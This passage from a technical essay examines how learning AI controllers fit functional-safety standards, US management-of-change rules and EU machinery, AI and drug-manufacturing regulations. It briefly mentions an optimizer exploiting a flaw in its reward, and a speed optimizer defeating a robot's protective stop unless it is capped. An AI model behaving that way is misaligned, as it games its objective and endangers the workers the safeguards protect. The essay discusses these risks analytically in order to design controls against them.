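| D | Outside the safety function, with separation and limits that prevent any effect on it | The same optimizer, confined to pressures well below the trip |

A second scale classifies the technology. Class I is AI that engineers can develop and review with existing safety standards, such as a simple linear formula whose coefficients they can check. Existing methods only partly cover Class II, but additional tests and safeguards can cover the rest. No known set of methods reduces the risk enough for Class III.

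TR 5469 regards Class I as assurable at every level. It allows Class II at levels A1 to C with extra requirements chosen for the application. Class III is acceptable only at level D, where safety depends on the separation, not on the AI.

According to the footnotes to this classification, systems at levels A1 to C may learn only during development, and online learning is possible only at level D. The report's example of level C is AI that raises or lowers the demand on a safety system, as the learning controller did in the overpressure calculation. Under this scheme, the plant would have to freeze that controller or restrict it enough that it no longer affected the trip.

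Several systems that learn online would have trouble meeting this condition. The accelerator optimizers sometimes triggered the interlocks, which puts them at level C. A strict reading seems excessive for an accelerator, where triggering an interlock usually only forces a restart. It seems right for the reactor, because every extra demand is another chance for the trip and the relief valve to fail together. The classification is only an example in a report that sets no requirements, so plant operators can depart from it if they have a good argument.

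The report gives several reasons for caution. Continual improvement gradually moves a system's behaviour away from what engineers tested. An optimizer may also exploit a flaw in its reward. The report warns that software that controls process parameters and explores at random, without being properly isolated from the dangerous process, is at least as risky as a robot that explores its surroundings.

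Its annex also connects learning with the older standard by giving a robot's learning from its own experience as an example of dynamic reconfiguration, because the robot's internal weights change. It contrasts this with regular updates that people manage through a process. A retrained controller therefore fits the existing rules much better than one that learns online.

For a frozen Class II function, TR 5469 suggests four checks on the test data. For the reactor, engineers would ask whether the data include every cause of overpressure in the hazard study, cover the reasonable variations of each cause, and contain enough examples of each, and whether small changes in the measurements leave the decision unchanged. These checks can fail, as with the clogged transmitter, because a cause missing from the hazard study will also be missing from the tests.

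### The specification that is meant to follow

A joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing a three-part technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, meant to take this work further. The British Standards Institution's *New Work Item Proposal* describes Part 2 as guidance that covers the same three uses of AI as TR 5469. Part 3, which gives examples of application, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*.

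The scopes of Parts 2 and 3 do not specifically cover learning in service. BSI's statement of purpose mentions AI's potential for "adaptive learning" and the difficulty of validating it, but sets no rule for either. Plant operators who want to use online learning near a safety function therefore have little to rely on beyond the footnotes in TR 5469.

### When a parameter update is a change

US law approaches the problem through management of change. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires plants that handle highly hazardous chemicals to have written procedures for changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures. The rule, which DOE's *Management of Change* (2004) reproduces, exempts a "replacement in kind", meaning a replacement that meets the original design specification. The Environmental Protection Agency has a parallel rule. As CustomsMobile's *Management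 of change* sets it out, a plant must address five points before any change:

- the technical basis for it
- its effect on safety and health
- modifications to operating procedures
- how long it will last
- who has to authorize it

Neither rule mentions a controller that adjusts its own parameters. When such a controller moves a setpoint, the equipment and the program stay the same, but an accident that CSB investigated shows why this is a weak reason to say that nothing has changed. CSB's *Management of Change* (2001) describes how a storm cut the power to the Equilon refinery in Washington State in 1998 and left a drum partly filled with hot, tarry oil. About a day and a half later, the bottom of the drum felt cool and the thermometers on its outer surface read 110 °C, so staff opened it. The core was still far hotter, and calculations would have shown that the drum needed weeks to cool.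 Oil vapour escaped and caught fire, killing six people.

The drum was in a condition that the written procedures did not cover, although no one had altered it. The CSB concluded that management of change should also apply to abnormal situations and departures from standard operating conditions. By that reasoning, a controller that moves a plant outside its reviewed conditions has made a change, even if its code is the same.

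The most useful test is whether an update could invalidate an assumption in the hazard analysis. Changing a gain from 4 to 5 within a tested range of 3 to 6 normally does not, but raising the maximum permitted pressure from 6.5 to 7 bar does, because it leaves less time before the trip. Giving the optimizer a new reward, another sensor to read or another valve to move should also count as a change, even if its outputs look the same at first.

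Learning also complicates the exemption for replacements in kind. If a technician replaces a faulty transmitter with an identical model, the rule requires no review of the new transmitter. But a controller that had learned to correct for the old transmitter's error, as BCOOLER did, would now correct for an error that no longer exists. The plant should treat the replacement as a change for the controller, and reset or retest whatever it had learned about that sensor.

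### Approving every update or a range

A plant can approve each update individually, or approve a range in advance and let the controller move within it. Individual approval gives the clearest record, because someone has examined the exact version that runs. It works well when new versions are rare, as with the controller at ENEOS. If each review takes an hour, weekly updates require 52 hours of review a year, but updates every minute would require about 300 full-time reviewers. Reviewers would start approving updates without reading them long before updates became that frequent.

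Testing a range of controller settings takes more work at the start. Three gains and one setpoint have 16 combinations of highest and lowest values, so testing each against 20 disturbances takes 320 simulations. Engineers should add combinations from inside the range, because the worst one may not be at the extremes. They also need to limit how fast the controller can change the values.

This does not work for the internal weights of a neural network. A network might have 10,000 of them, and nobody can say what a safe range for each would be. The plant has to limit the network's outputs instead. For the reactor, the approval might read:

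> The controller may choose a pressure setpoint from 5.5 to 6.5 bar and change it by up to 0.1 bar an hour. A fixed program outside the learning software enforces both limits. The approval lasts six months.

OSHA's five points fit such an approval reasonably well. The simulations supply the technical basis, the hazard analysis covers the effect on safety, and the expiry date sets how long the change will last. The operating procedures can cover how staff recognize the limits and what they do when the controller reaches one. The approval should also name who may widen the range, and the controller should never be able to do so.

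CSB's advice supports this approach, although it was meant for human operators. The CSB recommends defining safe limits in advance, training staff to recognize significant departures from them, and authorizing changes at a level that matches the risk.

The weakness of a range is that it approves combinations nobody has tried, on a plant that will not stay as it was during the tests. Fouling might make the reactor respond more sharply at 6.5 bar than it did in the simulations. The approval therefore needs a condition that ends it early. The overpressure calculation allowed one demand on the trip in ten years. If that rate is correct, the chance of two or more demands in one year is

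1 − e⁻⁰·¹ × (1 + 0.1) ≈ 0.5%

A second demand within a year is thus strong evidence that the assumed rate is wrong. The plant should then freeze the controller, or go back to the old one, until engineers find the cause.

A sensible plant would use both methods, with engineers approving each new algorithm, reward, sensor or retrained version individually and allowing small numerical adjustments within a tested range. But a range that is acceptable for an ordinary controller is not automatically acceptable for a safety function. The safety trip can still shut down the process after a bad adjustment to the controller, but a bad adjustment to the trip itself may leave only the relief valve as protection.

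### Should safety functions learn?

The best argument for learned safety functions is that they might recognize dangers that a single threshold misses. A network could combine 50 measurements and detect a runaway reaction before any of them crosses its limit. In the third case of the overpressure calculation, a detector that used other sensors and caught 70% of the demands would increase the expected time to a burst from 970 to about 3,200 years.

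Simple sensors can often do the same job, though. At Mitsui, an ordinary alarm on the nitrogen flow would have given staff early warning. A learned function is easier to justify where engineers know a hazard exists but cannot find a measurement that reveals it in time.

The case against using AI in safety functions rests mainly on the difficulty of verifying it. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) notes that the measures in IEC 61508's tables suit programmed software, and that methods for avoiding and removing faults in AI differ considerably. One could write new tables for AI, but each measure would have to be as effective as its traditional counterpart at the same safety integrity level (SIL). According to the paper, AI can hardly meet that requirement in practice. At SIL 4, for example, a function may fail at most once in 10,000 demands.

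Testing alone can support only modest claims. To show with 95% confidence that a function fails less than once in 100 demands, the upper limit of SIL 2, engineers need about 300 representative demands without a failure. For the upper limit of SIL 4, they need about 30,000. A simulator can generate that many in a day, but if it leaves out the clogged transmitter, the tests don't show whether the function would work with one.

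Learned functions are also hard to repair one fault at a time. In ordinary safety software, engineers can usually trace each hazard to the code that handles it and test that code separately. TR 5469 notes that many AI systems lack this separation. Training a network on more examples of a blocked vent may make it worse at recognizing a runaway reaction, so engineers also have to repeat the earlier tests.

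A plant can get some of the benefit without relying on the learned function. It can let a frozen detector shut down the reactor but never block the conventional trip, and leave the detector out of the risk calculation. If the detector misses a danger, the plant is no worse protected than before, provided that staff do not come to depend on it. However, one false alarm a month would mean 12 extra shutdowns and restarts a year, each with its own risks.

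Supporters of learned safety functions can also point to the history of programmable controllers. According to Lundteigen, many engineers in the 1980s doubted that such controllers belonged in safety systems. They thought software was harder to understand than relays, could hide faults for years, was too easy to change, and lacked mature development methods. The first edition of IEC 61508 followed in 1998, and programmable safety systems are now normal. AI may also become accepted, although Ladkin still called verifying it in safety-critical systems an open question in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (2024). The precedent supports frozen functions much more than online learning, because engineers came to trust safety software under rules that kept an approved program unchanged until someone authorized a new version.

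## European rules for machines that change after sale

The technical specification on AI and functional safety is still a draft, but a European Union law that covers learning machines takes effect on 20 January 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive and sets safety requirements for powered equipment with linked parts, at least one of which moves. It clearly covers a packing robot. A distillation column is mostly vessels and pipes, so the regulation applies more obviously to its pumps and compressors than to the software that runs the whole column.

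A factory that builds a machine for its own use has the same duties as a manufacturer that sells one, so it cannot avoid the rules by training a safety camera in-house. The regulation exempts machinery specially designed for research and for temporary use in laboratories. A robot built for a three-month project might qualify, but a self-driving laboratory that combines commercial robots and runs for years probably would not.

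### Who has to examine a learning safety system

Manufacturers of most machines assess their own products and declare that they meet the law. Part A of the regulation's Annex I lists six categories for which the manufacturer must involve a notified body, an independent organization authorized to carry out such assessments. Four of the categories are ordinary equipment, such as vehicle lifts. The other two concern machine learning:

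- safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions (point 5)
- machinery with such systems built in, if nobody has sold the systems separately (point 6); the requirement then covers only those systems, not the whole machine

A safety function carries out a protective measure, and its failure could increase a risk. A safety component may consist entirely of software. In the recitals, which explain the reasons for the law, the European Union justifies the outside assessment on the grounds that these systems depend on data and are opaque, autonomous and connected.

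The manufacturer can have the notified body examine a specimen of the design, approve the company's quality system, or verify each machine. Examining a specimen works well for products that stay identical after they leave the factory. Copies of a system that learns in service diverge over time, so the notified body also has to assess how the system learns and what limits its changes.

### Limits, logs and correction

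Under the safety requirements in Annex III, the manufacturer's risk assessment must cover hazards from any intended evolution of the machine's behaviour that is foreseeable at the time of sale, and must set the limits of the safety functions. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in ways that could lead to a hazardous situation, even during a learning phase.

Machines with self-evolving behaviour that can operate at varying levels of autonomy must meet further requirements. They must stay within their defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct them at all times to keep them safe. Where relevant, they must also give operators an understandable account of what they will do next and why. An intervention may still fail to help, as the Mitsui explosion showed.

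The scope of the ban on hazardous changes depends largely on how the word "could" is interpreted. Almost any change to a safety function could be dangerous in some imaginable situation, so a strict reading would rule out any learning in safety functions. A more practical reading would let the system learn within limits that the manufacturer has shown to be safe.

The European Union also requires two kinds of record. One is a log of interventions and uploaded versions of safety software, which must cover the five years after each upload. The other is data on the decisions of software-based safety systems in self-evolving machines, which must be kept for one year. Both are meant to prove conformity when a national authority asks, so they will not create the public accident register that self-driving laboratories lack.

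These rules fit retraining better than online learning. If a manufacturer uploads a new version every quarter, the log shows which version made each decision. But if a system changes its own weights every minute without an upload, its recorded decisions may be impossible to reproduce unless it also saves the weights. Saving them every minute takes about 21 gigabytes a year for a small network with 10,000 four-byte weights, which is cheap to store. A camera system with 10 million weights would need 21 terabytes a year, so the manufacturer would have a reason to make it learn less often.

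### One robot cell, two readings

The regulation does not define "self-evolving". Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, describes two possible readings. The narrow one covers only systems that continue to learn after deployment, while the broad one also covers models that adjusted their parameters during training and were then frozen. Most AI systems in use are frozen, so the narrow reading would leave the two categories almost empty.

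One example is a robot that packs boxes in an open cell. A camera system stops the robot when a person comes within 1.5 metres. Detection and braking take half a second, during which a person walking at 1.6 metres a second covers 0.8 metres. Other software learns which robot speed setpoint packs the most boxes.

| System | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Learned speed optimizer | No mandatory outside assessment; the duties on self-evolving machines apply only if it keeps learning | No mandatory outside assessment; those duties could apply even if it is frozen |
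| Frozen camera system that stops the robot | Outside either machine-learning category, though it may need an outside assessment for another reason | Mandatory outside assessment |
| Camera system that keeps learning | Mandatory outside assessment | Mandatory outside assessment |

On both readings, the optimizer does not need the outside assessment because it is used to pack boxes and has no safety function. It can still defeat the protection by raising the robot's speed. If detection and braking then take a full second, a person covers 1.6 metres in that time and reaches the robot before it stops. The general rules on control systems forbid uncontrolled changes of this kind, so the manufacturer needs a fixed speed cap that the optimizer cannot alter.

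If the manufacturer sells the frozen camera separately, the choice between the two readings matters less than it seems to. Until better standards exist, the camera will probably need a notified body either way. Part B of Annex I lists protective devices that detect people. The manufacturer may assess such a device itself only if it follows harmonised standards (European standards that the EU has officially recognized) that are specific to the category and cover all the relevant requirements. According to the minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), participants worried that existing standards covered the new requirements only partly, especially on AI.

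Point 6 covers built-in systems, but Part B has no equivalent entry for built-in detectors. On the narrow reading, a manufacturer that builds a frozen camera system into an otherwise unlisted robot could therefore apparently assess the whole machine itself, even though the same network could need an outside examiner if sold separately.

The learning camera's category is clear, but the assessment is hard to pass because the manufacturer has to show that no change the camera makes to itself could create a hazard.

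### What the wording supports

The recitals support both readings. One exempts software "incapable of learning or evolving" and programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. A frozen network cannot learn in service, which favours the narrow reading, but its developers trained it instead of programming its rules, so it does not fit the exemption neatly. The requirement to assess an "intended evolution" of behaviour over the machine's life also favours the narrow reading, because it suggests change after sale. The broad reading has support in the opacity of frozen networks and their dependence on data, which are reasons to examine them too.

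The narrow reading fits the words better, since a frozen network does not evolve by itself in any ordinary sense, but the stated reasons favor the broad reading. A vision system trained without images of workers in reflective suits can fail to stop the robot when such a worker approaches, whether or not the system is still learning. Freezing the network makes testing more useful but does not ensure that the manufacturer tested the right cases.

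A camera whose network is retrained falls between the two. If engineers collect new images, retrain the network and release a version every quarter, people direct the evolution, and the narrow reading would probably exclude the system. If the software collects images, retrains and installs the new version by itself every night, calling each version "frozen" would be a weak argument for excluding the system, because nobody has examined that version before use.

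ETUC, the European trade union confederation, describes the regulation as requiring a notified body when AI is part of a safety function, which is close to the broad reading. Officials have not settled the matter. In the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026), the experts drafting the official guide reported a "wide variety of positions" on AI safety functions, so their subgroup leader had written a base text for others to comment on.

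IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a web page last updated on 11 November 2026, reports that the Commission's expert group endorsed four draft chapters of the official guide on 5 November. One covers protection against tampering and cyberattacks, but none covers AI safety functions. The tampering chapter still lacked the drafting group's full approval ten weeks before the law was due to apply. The finished guide will not be legally binding. At the April meeting, during a discussion of seat belts, member states warned that courts would follow the legal text over an optional interpretation.

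A manufacturer that has to decide now would be prudent to involve a notified body for any trained safety function, whether or not it is frozen. The assessment may turn out to have been unnecessary, but a manufacturer that relies on the narrow reading may have to withdraw its product from the market if an authority or a court disagrees. According to the European Commission, certificates issued under the 2006 directive remain valid until they expire, but a product with a learning safety function may need a supplementary certificate that covers the new AI requirements.

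### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The EU's general AI law, the AI Act of 2024, would have added a second set of rules. It treats an AI system as high-risk if it is either a safety component of a product or the product itself, and the product must undergo third-party assessment. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* gives the example of a vision system that detects people, which both laws could cover.

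The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), called the Digital Omnibus on AI, moves machinery to a part of the AI Act's annex where most of the Act no longer applies directly. The EU published it on 24 July 2026, and it entered into force three days later. The Commission must instead add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers granted by Parliament and the Council. These must apply by 2 August 2028. The Omnibus also postponed the AI Act's direct rules for high-risk AI in other products to that date.

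Under the Omnibus, the two categories for self-evolving safety functions still apply from January 2027, and manufacturers face further requirements about 18 months later. Parliament and the Council have two months to object to a delegated act and can extend this by another two. The Commission could therefore adopt the final text as late as spring 2028 and still meet its deadline, leaving manufacturers only a few months to comply. In the meantime, manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act to show that high-risk systems meet the corresponding machinery requirements.

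The dispute over "self-evolving" may decide who has to meet the new requirements. They apply to systems that the AI Act classifies as high-risk, and that classification requires the product to be subject to third-party assessment. If the narrow reading exempts a robot from that assessment because its built-in camera no longer learns, the delegated act may not apply to it either. Both would apply if the camera kept learning.

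The Omnibus also clarifies that AI used solely to optimize non-safety aspects of performance is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. If the robot has a fixed speed cap, a faulty optimizer can at worst slow down packing. Without the cap, it could make the robot too fast to stop in time, so the exemption should not apply. Separating the optimizer from the hazard therefore strengthens the safety argument and simplifies the legal position.

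*Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025), a joint industry paper, warned that companies and authorities might interpret the new requirements differently. According to IBF Solutions, it asked that the AI provisions not apply until at least 24 months after the official guidance is complete. The guidance is still a draft, which supports the concern about uncertainty. But the proposal would make the start date of a safety law depend on a committee's progress, and would give anyone who wanted a longer delay a reason to keep arguing over the draft.

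Worker representatives object to the new arrangement. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* argues that AI increasingly does jobs once left to mechanical safeguards or human judgement, and that its failure can kill. The Omnibus requires a level of protection consistent with the AI Act, so moving the rules need not weaken them. However, for manufacturers and workers, the move replaces a finished text with a delegated act that the Commission has yet to write. The best test of the objection will be whether that act keeps the AI Act's duties on human oversight, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents.

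### Feedback loops and planned changes

The Commission's requirements must reflect the relevant parts of the AI Act, including its rules on robustness. Article 15 of the amended Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers systems that continue to learn after sale. Their developers must eliminate the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible.

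The learning camera could easily develop a feedback loop if it labels its own images and retrains on them every night. For example, when a worker in grey overalls stands against a grey wall, the network might give a 45% probability that the image shows a person. The threshold is 50%, so the software labels the image as empty floor. After training on that label, the network might give the next such image only 35%. The A-Lab's software could pass its own errors to its planner in much the same way. A floor mat that detects a person's weight would supply a label that does not depend on the camera's software.

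Under Article 43 of the AI Act, a learning system doesn't need a new assessment for changes that its provider determined in advance and documented at the initial assessment. This resembles approving a range of settings in advance. The delegated act doesn't have to reflect Article 43, but it does have to reflect the Act's rules on technical documentation, which require a description of such changes.

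Under the Machinery Regulation, a modification is "substantial" only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, it creates a hazard or increases a risk, and it requires certain new protective measures. Anyone who carries out a substantial modification professionally takes on the manufacturer's duties, including a new assessment. A factory that adds a speed optimizer to an old robot could take on these duties if the higher speed requires another protective device and changes to the safety control system.

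A plan for the learning camera might allow it to increase the stopping distance from 1.5 metres to as much as 2.5 metres, but never to reduce it below 1.5. An examiner can test both ends of that range. A promise that the camera "will improve its detection of people" would be useless, because it would make almost any change count as foreseen. Even a plan that only allows longer distances has a drawback, because a robot that stops whenever someone walks past at 2.4 metres will annoy its operators, who may look for a way to bypass the camera.

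### Drug factories and static models

Europe's medicines inspectors proposed a simpler rule that would keep systems that learn during use out of the most important jobs. Drug manufacturers follow good manufacturing practice (GMP), rules meant to ensure that every batch is safe and of the right quality. Inspectors from the European Medicines Agency (EMA) drafted a new Annex 22 on AI with PIC/S, an international body of drug inspectorates. PIC/S's *Joint stakeholders consultation on the revision of Chapter 4* announced the annex, and the consultation ran from 7 July to 7 October 2025.

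According to cgmptrend's *Annex 22* (2025), the draft covered static, deterministic models. A static model does not change during use, and a deterministic one always gives the same output for the same input. GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that the draft said dynamic, adaptive and probabilistic models, including large language models, should not be used in critical applications. European Pharmaceutical Review notes that the draft allowed for language models in non-critical uses.

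Under this draft, a manufacturer could use a frozen network to reject cracked tablets, but not one that updated itself after each batch. One argument for the restriction is the amount of testing that updates would require. To show with 95% confidence that a camera misses fewer than one cracked tablet in 1,000, a manufacturer would have to test it on about 3,000 cracked tablets, and the camera would have to catch them all. Repeating that test for a camera that updated itself daily would take more than a million cracked tablets a year.

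The same rule would affect a controller that sets a fermenter's temperature. Where the temperature is critical to the drug's quality, a frozen policy could qualify if it always picks the same setting in the same state. A Bayesian optimizer that refits its model after each batch would not qualify, even if every temperature it could choose lay within a range the manufacturer had already validated.

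Results like that last case make a blanket restriction hard to defend. Many respondents to the consultation said the guidance should not prohibit particular technologies outright. GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations* reports that they preferred a risk-based approach that would consider how critical a task is and what the software is intended to do.

The objection is stronger against the requirement for deterministic output than against the requirement for static models. A probabilistic model can be tested as a fixed system, and storing its random seed can make its output repeatable. If inspectors later ask why the software passed a faulty batch, the manufacturer can rerun the calculation. With an adaptive model, the manufacturer can do this only if it has saved every version, and each new version still needs its own tests. A risk-based rule could reasonably allow probabilistic models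 with independent checks sooner than online learning in critical tasks.

EMA has been reconsidering the restriction and planned a workshop on the annex for 30 June and 1 July 2026. IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026) found no adopted text by August 2026. According to Scilife, a software supplier, the inspectors aim in their work plan to give the Commission a final version in the last quarter of the year. Scilife notes that this is a target, not the date the rules take effect. Drug manufacturers remain bound by the existing GMP rules. The current annex on computerized systems had its last major update in 2011 and was not written with machine learning in mind.
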